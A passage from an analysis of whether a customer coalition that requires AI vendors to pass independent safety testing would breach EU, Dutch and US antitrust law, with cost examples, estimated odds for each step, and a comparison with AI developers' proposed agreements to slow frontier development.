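Exceeding the 15% threshold only means an authority has to look more closely, and it would probably find little harm in retail banking. If AI services make up 3% of a bank's variable costs and the standard raises their price by 5%, the bank's variable costs rise by 0.15%. Banks can infer almost nothing about one another's prices from having such a small part of their costs in common.

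If the coalition makes 35% of purchases, the outcome is close to even but slightly favours the coalition. A refused vendor could still compete for the other 65%. When buyers must make most of their purchases through a group, the European Commission considers how much of their demand this obligation covers, how long it lasts and what share of the market they hold. The coalition's promise covers all its members' AI purchases, so an authority would probably assess it in the same way.

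If the promise did restrict competition, the coalition would need an exemption. The Commission accepts that joint buyers can lead suppliers to introduce better products, but the benefit must reach the members' customers, and competition must remain in both the purchasing and the selling market. Proving that the promise was indispensable would be harder, because a vendor could cite *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), in which Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, argues that companies can draw their rivals towards safer practices without any agreement. He says job candidates told Anthropic's competitors which practice had made them choose Anthropic, and the competitors then took more interest in it. He thinks customers sometimes have a similar effect.

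This evidence is anecdotal and comes from a company that benefits from its reputation for safety. But it supports the Commission's starting point that companies can act separately, so the coalition would need evidence that its members had tried acting separately and failed.

**Excluding a named vendor** is probably unlawful if the vendor has no way to regain the members' business. The members would have agreed not to buy from it without negotiating for anything, which is close to a buyer cartel. The smaller coalition could argue that it bought too little to have any effect, but that argument fails if an authority finds a restriction by object. A temporary suspension during open negotiations is much safer. In the Commission's example of the retail alliance that stopped ordering biscuits and juice, each chain decided for itself which of the manufacturer's products to drop. The coalition's members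 could likewise each decide which of the vendor's services to suspend.

### What changes when there are few vendors

A small number of vendors can help the coalition's case, because a developer that customers cannot easily replace can refuse the coalition's terms and survive. The members may suffer instead, because refusing one of four vendors leaves them with only three.

Small vendors have less reason to comply because the cost of testing does not shrink with their sales. Suppose every vendor earns 40 cents above its direct costs on each euro of sales, and the coalition buys 12% of each vendor's output. The coalition's business is then worth €14.4 million a year to a vendor with €300 million in sales, which will spend €4 million on testing to have it. A vendor with €20 million in sales will refuse, because the same share is worth only about €1 million to it.

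On these figures, a vendor needs annual sales of about €83 million before testing pays for itself. If the coalition makes 35% of purchases, the threshold falls to about €29 million. The larger coalition therefore gets more vendors to meet its standard, but it does more damage to those that don't. The vendor with €20 million in sales would lose €7 million in sales instead of €2.4 million.

An average can also hide how much one vendor depends on the group. The smaller coalition spends €120 million a year. If €12 million of that goes to the vendor with €20 million in sales, the members account for 60% of its business. American courts would mostly treat that vendor's failure as harm to one competitor. The Commission is more concerned about suppliers that have invested specifically to serve the group, so it might give this vendor's position more weight.

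A standard that only the largest vendors can afford may make the market more concentrated. The coalition could defend its standard more easily if the testing required of a vendor depended on how dangerous its models could be. For example, a small model that sorts invoices doesn't need the same testing as one that can find flaws in banking software.

### Whether a lower risk of catastrophe can justify the promise

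A lower risk of catastrophe counts as a collective benefit under Article 101(3) only if it reaches the consumers who bear the cost of the agreement. This is easier to show for AI than it was for cotton, because a catastrophe would harm the banks' customers along with everyone else. With cotton, the benefits went to the growers, while the shoppers who paid for them lived far away.

The difficulty is proving how much the risk falls. Suppose the promise costs consumers €5 million a year, and those consumers are 10 million of the region's 50 million people. A catastrophe would do €500 billion of damage there, and they would bear a fifth of it, or €100 billion. They are fully compensated if the promise lowers the yearly chance of catastrophe by 0.005 percentage points, or one in 20,000.

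Because the damage would be so great, even a tiny reduction in its probability would be enough to justify the cost, but nobody can measure a reduction that small. The Commission would have good reason to be strict about evidence, since a group could justify almost any cost by multiplying a huge loss by a probability that no one can check.

The coalition would also have to show that the benefit comes from its promise. If a vendor refuses testing and sells the same model to other customers, the danger remains. The promise reduces the danger only if the vendor tests the model and then fixes or withholds it when the results are bad. This argument is unlikely to win an exemption on its own at present, although it is helped by the fact that the coalition has most influence over large vendors, which probably make the most dangerous models. Records of failures that outside testers caught before release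 would be better evidence, and the coalition could add the lower risk of catastrophe as a benefit it cannot fully quantify.

### The four steps under US law

Sharing information is almost certainly lawful in the United States too, given the Justice Department's 2006 letter on factory audits, as long as customers do not use the records as a list of vendors to punish.

Publishing the standard is very likely lawful under the rule of reason. Unlike the makers of steel conduit and boiler devices, the members have no motive to keep a rival's product out, because they don't make AI models. The FTC's case against the advertising agencies creates a small additional risk for the four banks. If the banks compete for customers on how safely they use AI, an enforcer could claim that a common standard ended that competition. The claim would be weak as long as each bank could ignore the standard or go beyond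 it.

A court would probably also apply the rule of reason to a promise to buy only from compliant vendors. A vendor that challenged the promise would first have to prove substantial harm to competition, which would be difficult if buyers of 88% of AI services were still free to choose that vendor. It would have a better chance if that share were 65%, particularly if it could show that vendors had closed or that prices had risen by more than the cost of testing.

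The coalition would then need to show that its agreement benefits competition. It could argue that customers cannot see how a model behaves under attack and that, as with the forklift sensor, no vendor will pay for an outside test until enough customers commit to buying tested models. The main weakness in this argument is that published test results might achieve much the same without that commitment.

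If the ruling against X stands, a vendor suing the coalition would probably fail to show antitrust injury, even if the coalition made 35% of purchases. A federal enforcer could still sue.

Excluding a named vendor is harder to defend because it gives the vendor no reason to test its models. A court might still apply the rule of reason, but it could condemn the boycott after a quick look if the coalition could show no benefit to weigh against the vendor's lost sales. The smaller coalition might avoid liability because it lacks market power.

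The table gives a rough chance that a court would find each step lawful. The estimates assume that members do not share prices or purchasing plans, try to influence vendors' prices, sell AI services, or own part of a vendor. The estimate for the last step also assumes that the vendor cannot regain the members' business.

| Step | EU and Dutch law, 12% of purchases | EU and Dutch law, 35% | US law, 12% | US law, 35% |
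|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing information on vendors | 95% | 90% | 95% | 90% |
| Publishing a shared standard | 95% | 90% | 90% | 85% |
| Promising to buy only from compliant vendors | 80% | 55% | 75% | 55% |
| Excluding a named vendor | 35% | 20% | 45% | 25% |

### Members that resell AI services or own part of a vendor

The US estimates fall sharply if some members also sell AI services. Suppose two of the twelve companies build customer-service software on AI models and sell it to hospitals. Their promise then limits what they offer as well as what they use. A hospital that wants cheap software built on an untested model can no longer get it from either company. The FTC similarly complained that the advertising agencies' clients could not easily find an agency that didn't apply the common standard.

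These two members would also lose much of the protection that the ruling against X gives to buyers, because they are resellers between the vendor and the hospital. If the vendor sells its software directly to hospitals too, the resellers are refusing to deal with a rival, as the lumber retailers did. A court might then apply the per se rule, and the coalition would not be able to justify its refusal by explaining its safety standard.

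A member that owns part of a vendor raises the same suspicion. For example, a member might spend €10 million a year on AI services and own 10% of an AI developer. The coalition then drops a competing developer that had been selling its members €30 million of services a year, and all of that business moves to the developer the member partly owns. If that developer earns 40% on those sales, its profit rises by €12 million, and the member's share is €1.2 million. Even if weaker competition raises the price of the member's own AI services by 5%, it loses only €500,000, whereas a member with the same spending but no stake would lose that amount with no offsetting gain.

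Some members of a buyer coalition may also have a stake in an AI vendor, since several of the largest technology companies both use AI services and invest in AI developers. A small passive investment may not be enough to bring the case under the per se rule, especially if the investor had no part in writing the standard. A member that controls a vendor or is developing a competing model creates a much greater legal risk for the group. In the EU, its participation could turn the refusal into a horizontal boycott, whatever the coalition's share of purchases.

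### How agreements among AI developers differ

Most of the debate about antitrust and AI safety has concerned the companies that develop AI. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) warned that competing AI labs could run into antitrust problems even when cooperating for a good purpose, such as making their claims about their systems easier to verify. It argued that the right governance procedures could let such cooperation benefit consumers. In 2021, Hua and Belfield examined the conflict between cooperation among developers and competition law, mainly EU law. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argued that labs need to cooperate to avoid a race in which each sacrifices safety for the next product, and asked governments to create specific ways for them to cooperate.

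In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed that developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress. He acknowledged that some of this coordination would be "legally challenging" and would need government support. He also committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, regardless of what other companies did.

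The essay appeared on 12 September. According to Huamani's Associated Press report (2026), *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Amodei asked the US government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported his proposals the same day. OpenAI's Sam Altman added that the company did not believe it had to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting work.

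Six days later, four people who paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. They claim that the companies agreed to slow down largely through the public exchange, and that slower progress makes a subscription less valuable. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, which antitrust law permits under Colgate, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption, which it permits under Noerr.

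The subscribers have two advantages over X. They are customers complaining about their suppliers, so antitrust injury should be easier to show, and the alleged agreement would limit how fast competing sellers improve their products. In the EU, the Commission treated a comparable agreement among carmakers as a restriction by object. The subscribers' case is weakest on proof of an agreement. Executives who endorse a proposal in public have not necessarily promised one another to carry it out, and under Twombly the subscribers must allege facts that make such a promise plausible. Their complaint also cites a July statement by senior employees about "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, which could help them because it suggests that slowing down made sense for a company only if its rivals did too.

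The request for an antitrust exemption met strong resistance. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported an attempt in Congress to help the developers, but Republican senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption, as Huamani reports. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, questioned the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The Trump administration called the bid "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, which describes the requested exemption as broad. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) dismissed the request as a ruse and proposed another structure for safety talks.

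Others think the companies may not need an exemption. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing procedures leave developers more room for joint safety work than the dispute suggests. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption, although many would welcome guidance or business review letters. One warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought *Professional Engineers* might forbid agencies to weigh safety against lost competition, and feared that allowing it would lead agencies to weigh many other social goals too. At least one would consider an exemption for explicit coordination. The Chamber is a business lobby and published the answers anonymously, so they show a range of informed opinion but are not a survey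 of the profession.

The coalition has a stronger legal position than developers who agree to slow down. Other customers can still buy the untested models that twelve customers refuse, but nobody can buy faster progress from a leading developer if all of them have agreed to slow down. The developers might also save money by competing less, whereas the coalition's members would face higher prices and a smaller choice of vendors. A court would therefore have less reason to suspect the members' motives, although it would be no more willing to accept safety itself as a defence.

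The coalition could lose this advantage if vendors used it to coordinate with each other. Suppose two vendors privately suggest that it refuse any model released less than 90 days after the vendor's previous one. Every vendor would then have the same reason to slow down and would know that its rivals did too. That would make the customers the hub of an agreement between competing vendors. A vendor can also influence the standard more subtly. For example, a requirement for permanent outside evaluators would suit Anthropic, which according to Amodei has already begun working with them, and would impose a new cost on any rival that had not. The coalition may have good reasons to require evaluators, but it should be able to show that it decided this independently.

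### Design choices that lower the legal risk

Nearly every change that makes the coalition safer in law also weakens its hold over vendors. Some of these changes cost it little.

| Design choice | Legal risk it reduces | What the coalition gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Record facts about vendors without recommending what to do | A court inferring a boycott, as in Eastern States | A common signal to leave a vendor |
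| Let an independent body run the tests and hear appeals | Biased standards, as in Hydrolevel and Allied Tube | Control over how strictly and quickly vendors are judged |
| Accept any equivalent test | Unequal access to the standard under the EU's soft safe harbour | Results that are easy to compare |
| Take a vendor back once it complies | A conditional refusal turning into a boycott of a named vendor | The power to punish past conduct |
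| Leave prices and release dates to each vendor | Price fixing and limits on output | Discounts, and any direct way to slow AI development |
| Keep each member's purchasing plans confidential, above all the banks' | Concerted practices under Article 101 | Knowledge of which members are keeping their promise |
| Bar resellers and owners of vendors from decisions on the standard | The per se rule on boycotts of rivals, and horizontal boycotts in the EU | Technical expertise |

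Barring resellers from the coalition's decisions may not be enough if they still promise to refuse the vendor. Leaving them out of the promise altogether is safest, but the coalition then loses the leverage of their purchases.

The members can reduce their legal risk most by dropping the promise to refuse vendors jointly. If they publish the standard and each decides alone whether to apply it, neither Section 1 nor Article 101 prohibits those separate decisions. But a vendor may then guess that most members will keep buying from it even if it doesn't meet the standard. The members can make the standard more persuasive by adopting the model contract clause at different times and for their own recorded reasons, as long as they don't coordinate this.

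Coalition members could keep some pressure on vendors by each committing 40% of their AI spending to those that meet the safety standard and spending the rest as they liked. If the coalition makes 35% of purchases, the commitment covers 14% of the market, and non-compliant vendors can compete for the other 86%. The European Commission would probably still apply its 15% threshold to the full 35%, in which case the coalition would not gain a presumption in its favour. But the coalition could better answer a claim that it had shut vendors out. The drawback is that a vendor could ignore the standard and still keep up to 60% of the members' business.

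The coalition could also pay for small vendors' tests, which would weaken the objection that its standard favours large vendors. Testing one vendor for €4 million a year would add about 3% to the smaller coalition's AI spending of €120 million and about 1% to the larger coalition's €350 million. The members should let any small vendor apply on the same terms and let the independent body choose the tester.

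A time limit helps under EU law because the European Commission considers how long a purchasing obligation lasts. After two years, the members could check whether vendors had started testing voluntarily, in which case the promise would no longer be indispensable. But some vendors might wait out the two years, and a vendor willing to comply might hesitate to pay for tests that customers could soon stop requiring.

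The members can ask the Commission, ACM or the US Justice Department about their plan before they make any promise. They would have to disclose the plan and perhaps wait months for an answer. Asking is still worthwhile for a purchasing promise, where the estimates are least certain, but hardly necessary for a neutral database.

Finally, Noerr allows the coalition to ask lawmakers to require outside testing of every vendor. A law would also cover vendors that sell nothing to the twelve members. But the members would have to accept whatever test lawmakers chose, and might wait years for it.
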